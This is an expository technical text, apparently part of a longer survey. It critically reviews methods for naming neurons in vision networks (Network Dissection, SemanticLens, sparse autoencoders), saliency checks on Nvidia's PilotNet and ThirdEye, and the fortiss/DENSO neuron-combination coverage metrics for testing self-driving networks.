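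Retraining a network can also make its neurons' names wrong. Zhou and colleagues retrained a network on scenes after it had learned ImageNet's objects, and only 139 of 256 neurons kept their concept. One switched from responding to white dogs to responding to waterfalls. A tester who relied on named neurons would have to name them again after every round of training.

The best evidence for a neuron's name comes from pictures that weren't used to choose it. Neuron 150 in the VGG-16 network had an IoU of only 9.0% for "airplane", and the network's training data had no airplane label. When Bau and colleagues tested the neuron on ImageNet, a single threshold on its peak activation separated airplanes from other objects with 85.6% accuracy, counting both groups equally. So a neuron can indicate fairly well that an object is present even if it outlines the object poorly, and presence is what matters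 for coverage. But errors add up when neurons are combined. If five neurons were each right 85.6% of the time and erred independently, all five would be right for only 46% of pictures.

Bau and colleagues also tested whether the named neurons affect the output by setting some of them to zero. The four neurons with the largest effect on "ski resort" had matched snow, mountains, houses and trees. Without these four, accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes fell from 81.4% to 64.0%. Without the top 20, it fell to 53.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Accuracy over all 365 classes fell only from 53.3% to 52.6%. They conclude that the object detection "is not spurious". The experiment shows that the network relies on these neurons to recognize ski resorts, but not that they matter because they detect snow, since removing a neuron that responds to any bright, smooth surface could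 have the same effect.

### Searching a network with words

Network Dissection can only assign names for which someone has outlined examples in images. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (Dreyer, Berend and colleagues, 2025) replaces the outlines with a vision-language model such as CLIP. CLIP turns pictures and text into vectors and is trained to place a picture's vector close to its caption's. SemanticLens represents each neuron as a vector in the same space.

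1. Collect the pictures that activate the neuron most. In the ImageNet experiments, 30 pictures were enough for a stable result.
2. Crop each picture to the part that matters to the neuron. For convolutional networks, a method called concept relevance propagation finds this part by dividing the neuron's activation backward through the layers.
3. Turn every crop into a vector with CLIP.
4. Average the vectors. The average stands for the neuron.

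To search for palm trees, the user turns the words "palm tree" into a vector too and ranks the neurons by

a = cos(neuron, "palm tree") − cos(neuron, empty prompt)

The cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. The empty prompt is the same phrase without the concept, such as "an image of a close up of", and subtracting it removes the similarity any neuron would have to such a phrase. To label a whole network, the software compares each neuron with a list of concepts and assigns the best match, or no name if no concept scores far enough above the empty prompt.

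In the last layer of ResNet50v2, an ImageNet classifier, Dreyer and colleagues found 146 neurons for dogs, 34 for insects, 32 for food and 31 for birds, but none for Angus or Hereford cattle. They read such gaps as a hint about which training pictures to add. That is a reasonable hint, but a network could also recognise Hereford cattle through several neurons that are each named for something else.

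A search does not show how the network uses a feature. *SemanticLens*, a web page from Fraunhofer HHI, where most of the researchers work, gives the example of searching for whether a network has learned that a blue-whitish veil is associated with melanoma. The similarity score shows only whether the pictures that most strongly activate some neuron look like a blue-whitish veil. To check for the association, SemanticLens must separately calculate the neuron's relevance, which is the share of the melanoma output assigned to it when that output is divided backward through the network.

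### What the audits found

An audit combines the two. The user lists the concepts that should matter for a class and those that shouldn't, then checks which of them the relevant neurons match. For "ox", Dreyer and colleagues listed curved horns and a wide muzzle as valid. Some relevant neurons matched these, but others matched palm trees, carts and Indian people, all of which often appear in ImageNet's ox pictures.

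They then checked the result without using the names. They used an image generator to make pictures with palm trees, carts or people but no ox. The network's ox score separated pictures with one of these features from real ox pictures almost perfectly, with an AUC above 0.98. (The AUC is the chance that a random ox picture scores higher than a random picture without one.) When the pictures had all three features, the AUC fell to 0.91, and "ox" was among the network's top five guesses for over half of them. Each feature alone had little effect, so a test set that included palm trees, carts and people only in separate pictures would have missed most of the problem.

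Dreyer and colleagues extended the audit to 26 further classes and found that each had at least one relevant neuron that did not match a valid concept. For example, snow mattered for "shovel", children for "screwdriver" and dark-skinned people for "steel drum". It is harder to say how much of this is a fault in the network, because the results depend on the lists and on how CLIP measures similarity. The researchers also point out that a neuron with several meanings gets a low score for valid concepts.

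Dreyer and colleagues audited a VGG-16 network for detecting melanoma in photographs of skin. It had neurons for valid signs such as the blue-white veil, but it also relied on rulers, plasters and reddened skin. They tried two remedies. They removed the neurons they had labelled as responding to such artefacts, 40 of the 512 in the penultimate layer. Separately, they retrained the network after deleting affected pictures and pasting artefacts at random into the rest. Both remedies raised accuracy on clean pictures, with accuracy for melanoma rising from 71.4% to 72.8%.

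However, removing the neurons hardly made the network less sensitive to the artefacts. When the researchers added a red tint, its accuracy on lesions other than melanoma still dropped by over 20%. Only retraining helped much. Everything the network computes from a picture passes through that layer, so the tint must have acted through some of the 472 remaining neurons, though their names didn't indicate this. A coverage count that looked for "red skin" only in the neurons with that name would miss them too.

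### Weaker responses

Both methods rely on a neuron's strongest responses, the top 0.5% or 1% of positions in Network Dissection and a few dozen pictures in SemanticLens. *CLIP-Dissect* (2022), another method that names neurons with CLIP, also checked its names against pictures further down the ranking. The names fitted the top 0.1% of pictures well, but many pictures in the top 1% and 5% had little to do with the name, although colour names fitted better. The check used neurons that had seemed easiest to interpret, so names probably fit the average neuron less well.

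The effect arises partly because ImageNet's validation set has 50,000 pictures in 1,000 classes, or about 50 per class. Even a perfect detector for one class would therefore have about 450 pictures of other things among its top 500. The name is still fine if the neuron's activations on those other pictures are near zero, but if they are at half the maximum, the next layer receives a substantial signal unrelated to the name.

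*Explaining Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Intrinsic Methods* (2024) tested whether networks use these weaker signals by masking the activations in one range at a time and recording how far the predictions shifted. The results suggested that networks use activations of every size, not only the highest. The paper also applied its naming method to networks with random weights and found some of the same labels. It treats activations with those labels as unspecialised and less important, so a name for a weak response may describe nothing that the network has learned.

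Even a mixture with no particular meaning can look meaningful when judged only by its strongest responses. In the rotation experiment, Zhou and colleagues found a random mixture whose most active patches made it look like a consistent head detector, but over the whole dataset it overlapped with heads less than the best single neuron did.

*Understanding CNN Hidden Neuron Activations Using Structured Background Knowledge and Deductive Reasoning* (2023) checks a neuron's proposed name more directly, by comparing the percentage of pictures of the named thing that activate the neuron with the percentage of other pictures that do. A neuron counts as activated when it reaches 80% of its maximum. A low first percentage means the neuron often misses the named thing, and a high second percentage means it often responds to other things. For coverage, it would make more sense to use the coverage criterion's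 own activation threshold, since a name tested at 80% of the maximum may not fit a neuron that counts as covered at 10%.

### Suppressors

Either method would give the name "lane stripe" to the lane-stripe neuron from the occlusion examples, which has z = 2s − 3g − 0.5 (s for stripe, g for shadow). The name correctly describes what excites the neuron, but enough shadow keeps the neuron inactive even when a stripe is present, so its inactivity doesn't mean there is no stripe.

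Network Dissection does register such misses. In the worked example, the six shaded stripe pixels in picture 2 enlarge the union and lower the score. But the score would fall by the same amount if the neuron failed to respond to those pixels because they were yellow, worn or far away. The percentage of stripe pictures that activate the neuron doesn't show the cause either. To find it, a tester would have to sort the stripe pictures into those that activate the neuron and those that don't, and look for what the second group has in common.

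In the vision transformers that Dreyer and colleagues examined, the last layer's activations can be negative because no ReLU comes before them. The researchers therefore treated every neuron as two, and described one by its highest activations and the other by its lowest. They did this to describe the neurons fully, not to search for suppressors, but it would serve that purpose too. In a ReLU network, this method needs the pre-activation z, because every picture that switches a neuron off gives the same activation of zero. Ranked by z, the lane-stripe neuron's lowest pictures would show deep shadow and no stripe (z = −3.5 at g = 1 and s = 0), and "shadow" would become the second half of its name.

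This matters for coverage because a feature combination often includes an absence, such as "guardrail present, glare absent". A tester who counts absences relies on what a neuron's inactivity means, but the evidence for the neuron's name comes from strong activations, which provide almost no evidence about inactivity.

### Neurons with several meanings

A polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated features. Bau and colleagues show a neuron in GoogLeNet, another scene classifier, that responded to white oval objects and to jets. A second neuron, which responded to horses and dogs, is less clearly polysemantic, because "four-legged animal" would cover both. Whether a neuron counts as polysemantic therefore depends partly on the words available to describe what it responds to.

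Dreyer and colleagues suggest that a narrow network such as ResNet18 has too few neurons for all the features it needs, so several features share a neuron. An experiment by Zhou and colleagues partly fits this explanation. When they widened the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet variant from 256 to 768 neurons, many more distinct concepts appeared, while accuracy stayed about the same. Widening the layer further, to 1,024 or 2,048 neurons, did not add a significant number of concepts.

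Both naming methods handle such neurons poorly. Network Dissection keeps only the best match, so a neuron for guardrails and crosswalks becomes a guardrail neuron, and a crosswalk will count as a guardrail in any coverage figure. SemanticLens averages the vectors of both kinds of picture. The average lies between "guardrail" and "crosswalk" and may match neither, or may match a third concept better. Dreyer and colleagues therefore also compute a polysemanticity score by dividing the neuron's pictures into two clusters and measuring how far the clusters' vectors diverge. In studies with more than 200 participants, their scores correlated with human judgements at above 0.74. A tester could use the score to leave doubtful neurons unnamed.

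Naming the feature a neuron responds to might not work for many neurons. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) describes each neuron by a weighted list of concepts and scores the description by how well it predicts the neuron's activations. The scores were higher than those of earlier methods but still quite low. The paper acknowledges that its method may have weaknesses but attributes much of the problem to neurons that have no short explanation. *Neuron-based explanations of neural networks sacrifice completeness and interpretability* (2020) argues for looking at a whole layer instead, because a single property of the image can account for the activity of several neurons.

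### Separating the features with a sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that tries to find such shared patterns. It takes the activations of a layer as a list of numbers, x, and rewrites them as a sum:

x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Each d is a fixed pattern over the layer's neurons, and each f is the strength of that pattern for the current picture. There are usually more patterns than neurons. Training pushes the autoencoder to reproduce x closely while keeping most of the f's at zero, so it learns patterns that can represent each picture with only a few active at once.

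Suppose one neuron responds to guardrails and crosswalks, and another responds to crosswalks and kerbs. A guardrail gives the activations (1, 0), a kerb (0, 1) and a crosswalk (1, 1). Neither neuron alone identifies a crosswalk, but the two together do, and an autoencoder with three features can learn a separate feature for each object. If a picture has both a guardrail and a kerb, and their effects add, the activations are again (1, 1). The autoencoder will then use its crosswalk feature, because one active feature is sparser than two. No method that reads only these two neurons could tell the two scenes apart. A real layer has hundreds of neurons and much more capacity to distinguish scenes, but an autoencoder with a separate feature for each object can still misread combinations of objects.

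*Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) provides evidence for this in vision models. It scores a feature by how similar the pictures that activate it are, as measured by a separate image encoder. Autoencoders produced more high-scoring features when they had more features per original neuron and when fewer features could be active at once. The pattern was much the same whether the encoder was CLIP or DINOv2, so it is unlikely to be a quirk of one of them. But the score doesn't measure whether a feature responds to every example of an object. A feature that responded only to sunlit guardrails could score very well and miss every guardrail in the rain.

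Dreyer and colleagues recommend sparse autoencoders for networks whose neurons are hard to interpret, but leave testing the autoencoders to later work. They did test a related method, a training penalty that pushes the network's own activations towards zero. If sparsity separates features, this penalty should also make neurons easier to interpret. The table gives their scores in per cent, without and with the penalty. Higher clarity and lower polysemanticity are better.

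| Network | Clarity | Polysemanticity |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet34 | 45.0 → 60.2 | 91.5 → 67.0 |
| ResNet50 | 47.7 → 56.4 | 89.3 → 87.7 |
| VGG-13 | 41.8 → 52.1 | 83.3 → 83.2 |
| VGG-13 with batch normalisation | 35.6 → 48.0 | 84.8 → 71.8 |

Clarity, which measures how alike the pictures that most strongly activate a neuron are, improved in all four networks. Polysemanticity fell a lot in two of them but hardly at all in the other two, so Dreyer and colleagues overstate the result when they write that the penalty improved interpretability in every respect they measured. The result doesn't refute the case for autoencoders, because an autoencoder provides extra features to spread things over and a penalty does not. But it is evidence against assuming that sparsity alone will separate mixed features in any given network.

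Autoencoder features are also named from the pictures that activate them most. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) groups neurons, directions and autoencoder features as quantities whose explanations need testing. Suppressors are a problem here too, because a feature value of zero doesn't show what suppressed it. The sum also only approximates x. The rest of the driving network normally uses x itself, so a fault can depend on the part of x that the autoencoder failed to reproduce, which no feature on the list would reflect.

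The tester chooses the length of that list. For a layer of 512 neurons, an autoencoder with four features per neuron has 2,048 features to cover, and one with sixteen has 8,192. The same test pictures could therefore give very different coverage percentages for the same network.

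## PilotNet: checking whether salient road features control the steering

Even a correctly named neuron may have little effect on where a car goes. Engineers at Nvidia instead looked for the parts of a road picture that control a network's steering, then moved those parts to see whether the steering changed. *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning* (Bojarski, Choromanski and colleagues, 2017) describes the experiment.

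PilotNet is a later name for Nvidia's DAVE-2 design, which has a fixed normalisation layer, five convolutional layers and three fully connected layers. Its output is 1/r, where r is the radius of the turn in metres, so a bend with a radius of 50 metres gives 0.02 and a straight road gives zero. Nvidia trained it on frames paired with human steering, and also on altered frames in which the car seemed to be off-centre or pointing the wrong way, each paired with a steering command that would bring it back.

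### Building the mask

The engineers wanted a saliency map that the test car's computer could draw as the car drove. *VisualBackProp* (Bojarski, Firner and colleagues, 2016) describes the method in detail.

1. In each convolutional layer, average all the channels into a single grid. The averaging comes after the ReLU, so no value is negative.
2. Enlarge the deepest grid to the size of the grid below it. Each value spreads over the positions that its filter covered, with every weight set to 1.
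3. Multiply the enlarged grid by the averaged grid below, position by position.
4. Enlarge the product and multiply it into the next grid down. Repeat until the result is as large as the image.
5. Rescale the result to run from 0 to 1. This is the mask.

Suppose one row of a layer's averaged grid is (1, 0, 2, 1), with a lane stripe at the first position and the line of a crosswalk at the third. The corresponding row in the next deeper layer is (3, 0), and that layer's filter covers two positions at a time. Enlarging the deeper row gives (3, 3, 0, 0), and multiplying the two rows position by position gives (3, 0, 0, 0). The crosswalk line had the stronger response in the lower layer, but it disappears because the deeper layer is inactive there. The method relies on deeper layers generally dropping irrelevant detail in this way.

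PilotNet's masks looked sensible. They marked lane lines and the lower edges of cars, but not a nearly horizontal crosswalk line. On a street without painted lanes they marked the parked cars, and elsewhere the grass at the edge of the road. The method was also fast, taking 2.0 milliseconds per mask in tests on similar networks, compared with 24.6 for layer-wise relevance propagation. *VisualBackProp* describes the two methods' results as very similar, but compared them by eye.

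### What the averaging removes

The mask can't show which neuron responded to a lane line. *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments* (Bojarski, Chen and colleagues, 2020) describes a later PilotNet whose last convolutional layer has 256 channels of 4 by 10 values. Averaging the channels gives a grid of 40 values, each of which combines 256 neurons.

The mask also loses the difference between exciting and suppressing. *VisualBackProp* defines a pixel's contribution to the last convolutional layer by following every path from the pixel upward, and then shows what the mask computes instead:

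contribution = p × Σ over paths of Π [a / (a + b)] × w

mask value = c × p × Σ over paths of Π a

Here p is the pixel's value and c is a constant. Each path is a chain of connections, and Π multiplies one factor per connection. For each connection, w is its weight, a is the activation of the neuron it leads to, and b is a bias which that neuron subtracts. The mask formula has no w, so it treats connections with negative and positive weights alike. Bojarski and colleagues argue that the two formulas are close when filters are small, because each pixel then has few paths. But having fewer paths doesn't correct the mask formula's treatment of negative weights, and Bojarski and colleagues leave open whether the two formulas rank the pixels in nearly the same order.

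In the shaded-stripe example, the lane-stripe neuron is inactive and adds nothing to its layer's average. The shadow neuron adds its 0.6, so the mask may mark the shadow just as it marks the stripe. In real pictures with shadows across the road, the masks marked lane markings only between the shadows. The shadows may have suppressed the neurons that respond to lanes, or the shaded markings may have been too faint to excite them, and the mask would look the same in both cases.

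The mask also doesn't use the three fully connected layers, which turn the last channels into a steering command. Replacing their weights with random numbers would ruin the steering but leave the mask unchanged, so the method would fail the first steps of Adebayo and colleagues' model test. There is a little evidence that the mask depends on training. Chen, Yoon and Shao (2019), in *Novelty Detection via Network Saliency in Visual-based Deep Learning*, trained one network on real steering angles and another on random ones. In the picture they show, the mask highlighted the edge of the road only for the first network. They call this experiment preliminary.

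### Moving the salient pixels

A mask could therefore look sensible but highlight features that don't control the car. *Vision-Language Cross-Attention for Real-Time Autonomous Driving* (2025) cites research in which Grad-CAM sometimes highlighted road edges that the driving network never used.

To check their masks, Bojarski and colleagues split each image into a salient part, made up of every pixel above a threshold in the mask plus a 30-pixel margin around those pixels, and a background containing the rest. They then shifted the salient part, the background or the whole image sideways by varying amounts, and recorded the median change in 1/r across 200 images.

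Shifting the salient part of the image changed the steering in proportion to the shift, and by nearly as much as shifting the whole image. Shifting the background had a much smaller effect. The paper describes these effects in words and a plot but doesn't give their sizes as numbers.

This is much better evidence than the masks alone, because the prediction could have failed. If PilotNet had steered by the treeline, moving the lane markings would have changed little. The effect of shifting the whole picture gives a scale for judging the two partial shifts. Both partial shifts tear the picture along the same borders, so the tears alone are unlikely to explain why their effects on steering differ.

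The main weakness is the size of the salient part. With a margin of 30 pixels, a single marked pixel grows into a patch about 61 pixels wide, and the input of the later PilotNet is 209 pixels wide. The salient part may therefore have included most of the road. Bojarski and colleagues chose the margin by trial and report no comparison with other regions of the same size, so a mask that marked the lower middle of every picture might have passed too.

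A median also hides exceptions. If the background had controlled the steering in 30 of the 200 pictures, the median would hardly have changed, though a safety tester would care most about those 30. Since all the salient objects moved together, the result also doesn't separate the lane line's influence from that of the car beside it.

A sideways shift can't detect every kind of cue, either. Nvidia made its altered training frames by warping images as if the world were flat, which tilts utility poles and other upright objects. Bojarski and colleagues warn in their 2020 account that a network might learn to steer by these distortions instead of the road. Moving a tilted pole sideways doesn't change its tilt, so the test could miss a network's reliance on it.

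Shifting image features is the wrong way to test a single neuron in a convolutional layer. When a lane stripe moves 20 pixels to the left, the response moves left within the channel, and the channel's mean and maximum stay almost the same. Covering or removing the stripe would be a better test. This insensitivity to position is also a problem for coverage. A guardrail on the left and a guardrail on the right can activate the same channels equally strongly but require opposite steering, and a count based on each channel's mean would not distinguish the two pictures.

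### ThirdEye: saliency maps as a warning signal

Later researchers used saliency maps to predict failures. Chen and colleagues trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and reconstructs it, on masks from ordinary road pictures. They counted a picture as unfamiliar if the autoencoder reconstructed its mask poorly. All 500 test pictures from an indoor model racetrack counted as unfamiliar, though such a track looks very different from a public road.

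Stocco, Nunes and colleagues (2022), in *ThirdEye*, applied the idea to a moving car. They ran a DAVE-2 network in the Udacity driving simulator and made a SmoothGrad map of each frame, averaging over 20 noisy copies. ThirdEye reduces the maps to one score in one of three ways:

- the average intensity of the map
- the average change from the previous map
- the error of an autoencoder trained on maps from normal driving

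The tool sets its alarm threshold using scores from sunny laps so that about 5% of normal scores would exceed it. In the better configurations, an alarm depends on the highest score within a one-second window.

The test laps contained 349 failures, and in most of them the car left the road. About a third came from laps in rain, snow, fog or darkness. The rest came from laps in sunshine, driven by 20 networks with deliberate faults, such as wrongly labelled training data. The baseline was SelfOracle, which applies an autoencoder to the camera pictures and uses no information from inside the driving network. The table gives averages for windows one, two and three seconds before a failure. The ThirdEye results use the change between maps. Recall is the percentage of failures with a warning, and precision is the percentage of warnings that were correct.

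| Cause of failure | ThirdEye recall | ThirdEye precision | SelfOracle recall | SelfOracle precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe weather and darkness | 100 | 30 | 87 | 23 |
| Milder weather | 96 | 34 | 98 | 23 |
| Faulty networks | 100 | 69 | 74 | 48 |
| All | 99 | 44 | 86 | 31 |

ThirdEye's clearest advantage is on faulty networks. Three seconds before a failure, its recall was still 100%, while SelfOracle's had fallen to 54%. This makes sense because SelfOracle relies on the camera image, which looks normal until the car has nearly left the road, while ThirdEye relies on a map that depends on the faulty network.

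But the test may have been too easy in how it counted false alarms. Stocco and colleagues state that they counted them on normal laps, which the fault-free network drove. By that method, a score that stayed above the threshold for a faulty network's entire lap would catch every failure without registering a false alarm. Elsewhere they write that precision refers to the abnormal conditions, so it isn't clear how much this matters. In the one failure they plot, the score does spike a few seconds beforehand.

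The summary comparison also looks more favourable than the table. The paper combines precision and recall into an F3 score, which gives recall more weight, and reports 80 against 33 in severe conditions. Calculating F3 from the average precision and recall gives 81 against 68. The gap may arise because averaging the scores from separate conditions can produce a lower figure, but the reported advantage of 142% would then depend heavily on the averaging method.

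Good warnings don't show that the maps correctly mark what controls the steering, and Stocco and colleagues never altered the highlighted regions to check this. In their formula for the change between maps, as written, increases and decreases cancel out, so if the highlighting moved from the lane to the sky with the same total intensity, the score would be zero. The score could work simply because unusual inputs and faulty networks produce unusual gradients. Comparing it with another internal signal, such as the raw activations, would help settle this, but they leave that to future work.

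### Interventions in 2026

In *SPHINX*, Do, Cao and colleagues (2026) split a driving network's hidden activations into a small set of learned concepts and mapped where the most important ones occurred in the picture. When they masked those regions in 13 frames of a steering sequence, the steering clearly departed from its original course. They also ran a control that the PilotNet experiment lacked, masking the same number of patches at random positions, which left the steering almost unchanged.

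Do and colleagues conclude that the highlighted regions are causally necessary, but 13 frames without numerical effect sizes are too little evidence for that. Random patches can also land on sky or buildings, so random patches of road would be a stricter comparison. Near the eighth frame, where the car turned hardest, masking the highlighted regions made little difference. Do and colleagues attribute that turn to the overall geometry of the scene, so the map did not locate what controlled the steering there.

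Other recent work intervenes without a saliency map. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) removes the object a model names in its written reasoning and measures how the planned path changes. *Physics-Grounded Causal Auditing of End-to-End Driving Planners* (2026) measures how far a planner relies on irrelevant road users. Some existing methods for choosing which road users to ignore made the planner more stable, but only by also hiding relevant ones.

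In *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026) come closest to testing individual learned features. They trained sparse autoencoders on a planner that receives one camera picture, the car's recent motion and the intended route. Keeping the motion and route fixed, they edited the picture to turn a green light red or to add a stop sign or a pedestrian, and recorded whether each feature rose or fell. They then raised the same feature directly and measured the change in braking. If a feature rises when a stop sign appears, raising it should increase braking, and if it falls, raising it should reduce braking. Unlike PilotNet's mask, this procedure can find features that a stop sign suppresses.

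The direction matched in 61% of cases, compared with about 50% for guessing. The correlation between the two effects was 0.172, so one accounts for only about 3% of the variation in the other. Gagvani and colleagues acknowledge that some features respond to the edit without affecting braking as expected. They also tested only the planned path, not driving in which each decision changes the next image.

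When the researchers combined 9,000 pictures with three routes and two motion histories, the route and motion history alone accounted for 67% of the variation in these features. A feature that responds to stop signs might therefore also activate because the car is already slowing down, and a coverage count would then record a stop sign that no test picture contained.

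## The fortiss and DENSO metrics for combinations of active neurons

To count feature combinations, testers have to decide which feature each neuron represents and which combinations of neuron states their tests should produce. In 2017 and 2018, a group at fortiss, the research institute of the Free State of Bavaria, proposed ways to make both decisions, partly with DENSO, a Japanese maker of car parts.

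### Tracing neurons to features

*Neural Networks for Safety-Critical Applications* (Cheng, Diehl and colleagues, 2017) starts from the safety standards for ordinary software, under which engineers must trace each requirement to the code that implements it and test that code against a coverage criterion such as MC/DC. Tracing doesn't suit a neural network because no line of its code implements a concept such as "pedestrian". MC/DC doesn't suit one either, because it depends on branches. A neuron with a smooth nonlinear function such as the arctangent has no branches, so a single test satisfies the criterion. A ReLU does act as a branch, but the number of branch combinations doubles with each added neuron.

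The group proposed replacing the first demand with neuron-to-feature traceability, in which engineers would state the feature that activates each neuron. They proposed replacing MC/DC with formal analysis, which proves that an output stays within limits for every input in a given range.

Cheng and colleagues tried this on a network that predicts how a car should move on a highway. Its input is 84 variables describing the car's own speed, the nearest vehicles and the road, rather than an image. Methods such as deconvolution gave them only partial understanding, and they don't list a feature for any neuron, even though this should be an easy case for traceability because every input already has a name.

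The formal analysis produced clearer results. When another vehicle is on the left, the network should never suggest moving left at speed. The researchers trained networks of several sizes on the same data and calculated the highest sideways velocity each could suggest in this situation. This maximum ranged from 0.47 to 2.11 metres per second across the five networks for which the calculation finished. A criterion based only on the data would give all five the same score, which is a good reason to examine the networks themselves as well.

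### Pairs of labelled conditions

Cheng, Nührenberg and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Dependability Metrics for Neural Networks*, proposed eight metrics. One of them, scenario coverage, uses only labels that people have given to the images. Suppose the labels record three conditions:

- weather: sunny, cloudy or rainy
- road surface: stone, mud or tarmac
- road direction: straight or curvy

There are 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 full scenarios, but scenario coverage requires only that every pair of values appear. Weather and surface give 9 pairs, weather and direction 6, and surface and direction 6, so the table has 21 cells. An image labelled sunny, stone and straight fills three cells, one for each pair of conditions. A second image labelled rainy, tarmac and curvy fills three more, which brings coverage to 6/21, or 29%. Adding an image of a cloudy, muddy, curvy road would bring it to 9/21. Nine well-chosen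 images can fill the table, half as many as covering all 18 scenarios would take.

The reduction is much greater with more conditions. *Quantitative Projection Coverage for Testing ML-enabled Autonomous Systems* (Cheng, Huang and Yasuoka, 2018), from the previous month, gives an example with 20 conditions of three values each, which produce 3,486,784,401 full scenarios but only 1,710 pairs. Its version of the metric can also require several images for an important cell, so that one picture of a rainy bend isn't enough.

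The fortiss and DENSO researchers tried the method with six conditions, including the weather, the number of lanes and whether a car was ahead. Starting from five images, their software repeatedly chose the combination that would fill the most empty cells in the table, and a driving simulator drew it. After six new images, the table was full. The 11 images cover every possible pair, while there are 72 possible full scenarios.

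### Pairs of neuron states

Labels record only what somebody thought to label. Cheng and colleagues therefore suggest building the same kind of table from the network's own neurons. They choose a layer near the output, where they expect high-level features, and take a positive ReLU activation as a sign that the neuron has detected its feature. Each neuron is then either on (1) or off (0) for a given image. The metric, neuron k-activation, measures how many on-off patterns the tests have produced over groups of k neurons:

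neuron k-activation = (number of cells filled by the tests) / (C(c, k) · 2ᵏ)

Here c is the number of neurons in the layer, and C(c, k) is the number of ways to choose k of them. A layer of 256 neurons has 32,640 pairs with four patterns each, which makes 130,560 cells. Triples give about 22 million cells. All 256 neurons together have 2²⁵⁶ possible patterns, a number with 78 digits.

With k = 1, the metric is ordinary neuron coverage for one layer, except that each neuron must also be off for at least one test.

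Any single image fills a quarter of the pair table, because it puts each pair of neurons in exactly one of four possible states. At 40% coverage, the remaining tests have therefore filled only a fifth of the cells that the first image left empty.

*Combinatorial Testing for Deep Learning Systems* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) introduced the same count at about the same time and called it dense coverage. The paper also defines a stricter metric, sparse coverage, which counts a pair only once the tests have produced all four of its patterns, so a single image scores zero. In the paper's example, four inputs produce 20 of the 24 patterns for the six pairs among four neurons, so dense coverage is 83%. Four of the six pairs are complete, so sparse coverage is 67%.

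In the fortiss group's May paper, Cheng and colleagues wrote that criteria based on a network's internal structure were less likely to bring direct benefits, because engineers can't enforce what a neuron means and can only work it out afterwards, for instance with saliency maps. The June paper proposes neuron k-activation without answering this objection.

### An invented example with three neurons

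Suppose a layer has three neurons, and a naming method has labelled them "pedestrian", "wet reflection" and "glare". The neurons and images here are invented to show the arithmetic. A tester has three images:

| Image | Pedestrian | Wet reflection | Glare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Each neuron is on at least once, so neuron coverage is already 100%. The pair table has 3 × 4 = 12 cells:

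| Pair | Both on | Only the first on | Only the second on | Both off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian, wet reflection | Image 3 | Image 1 | Image 2 | empty |
| Pedestrian, glare | Image 1 | Image 3 | empty | Image 2 |
| Wet reflection, glare | empty | Images 2 and 3 | Image 1 | empty |

The images fill 8 of the 12 cells, or 67%. If the names are right, the tester can also use the empty cells to decide what to photograph next. One of them combines a wet reflection with glare, as on a rain-soaked road under a low sun.

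Two more images would complete the table. One shows a wet road with reflections and glare but no pedestrian (0, 1, 1), and the other shows a plain dry road (0, 0, 0). Pair coverage is then 100%, but no image shows a pedestrian on a wet road with both reflections and glare (1, 1, 1). If the network fails only when all three occur together, these tests miss the fault. Counting triples would show the gap, since the five images fill only five of the eight triple cells. In a real layer, though, counting triples means tracking millions of cells.

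Whether pairs are enough therefore depends on the faults a network has. Ma and colleagues cite earlier research on ordinary software, where interactions between a few parameters caused most faults. They suggest that something similar may hold for neural networks, but they tested only pairs, so their experiment couldn't show what triples would have added.

### Combinations that no scene can produce

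An empty cell may represent a picture that cannot exist. When the conditions are labelled, an expert can often write a rule that identifies such cells. In the simulator experiment, one cell combined a one-lane road with a car in the second lane, so Cheng and colleagues marked it with an X and removed it from the total. This left 69 cells instead of 70, so the tests could reach 100% coverage.

The formula for neuron k-activation has no such correction and counts all C(c, k) · 2ᵏ cells, reachable or not. Ruling cells out by hand is risky even when the neurons have reliable names. A tester might consider "tunnel ceiling" and "blue sky" incompatible, but both are visible from a car leaving a tunnel.

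The network's weights can also make a cell unreachable. The six-neuron network from the introduction to coverage had three neurons in its first layer, with pre-activations A = 4p₁ + p₂, B = −2p₂ and C = −p₁ + p₂. Any two of them can be active at once, but no picture can activate all three. B is active only if p₂ is negative, and C only if p₁ is less than p₂. When both are active, p₁ and p₂ are both negative, so A is off. The coverage of this layer with k = 3 can therefore never reach 100%.

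Large networks probably have many unreachable patterns too. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, counted the patterns that occur across flat two-dimensional slices of the input space. In networks trained on handwritten digits, the number was roughly half the square of the number of neurons, or about 1,800 of the 2⁶⁰ possible patterns for 60 neurons. But a slice is a tiny part of the input space, and their general bound gives no useful limit when an image has more pixels than the network has neurons. They also counted patterns over the whole network, and a network could use few of these and still produce all four patterns for most pairs of neurons.

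A tester therefore can't tell from an empty cell whether a test is missing or the combination is impossible. Searching for an input that fills the cell may produce an image that no camera would record. *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models* (2021) used models of the training images to sort tests from three test generators on eight networks into valid and invalid ones. Across four coverage criteria, the invalid tests matched or exceeded the coverage of the valid ones in 72% of the comparisons. Those criteria concerned single neurons, but the pair formula doesn't exclude invalid images either.

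### What a wrong name does

The coverage percentage does not depend on the neurons' names. If the names in the three-neuron example were shuffled, the images would still fill 8 of 12 cells. A wrong name changes only what the tester believes the tests contain, so the tester cannot detect the mistake from the percentage.

If the "glare" neuron also responds to white vans, Image 1 may show a pedestrian beside a van on a dull day. The image still fills the cell for a pedestrian in glare, so the tester stops looking for such a picture. A cell can also stay empty when the test set already contains the scene. If the neuron responds only to glare near the top of the picture, a tester's photograph of a wet road under a low sun doesn't fill the cell, and the tester keeps searching.

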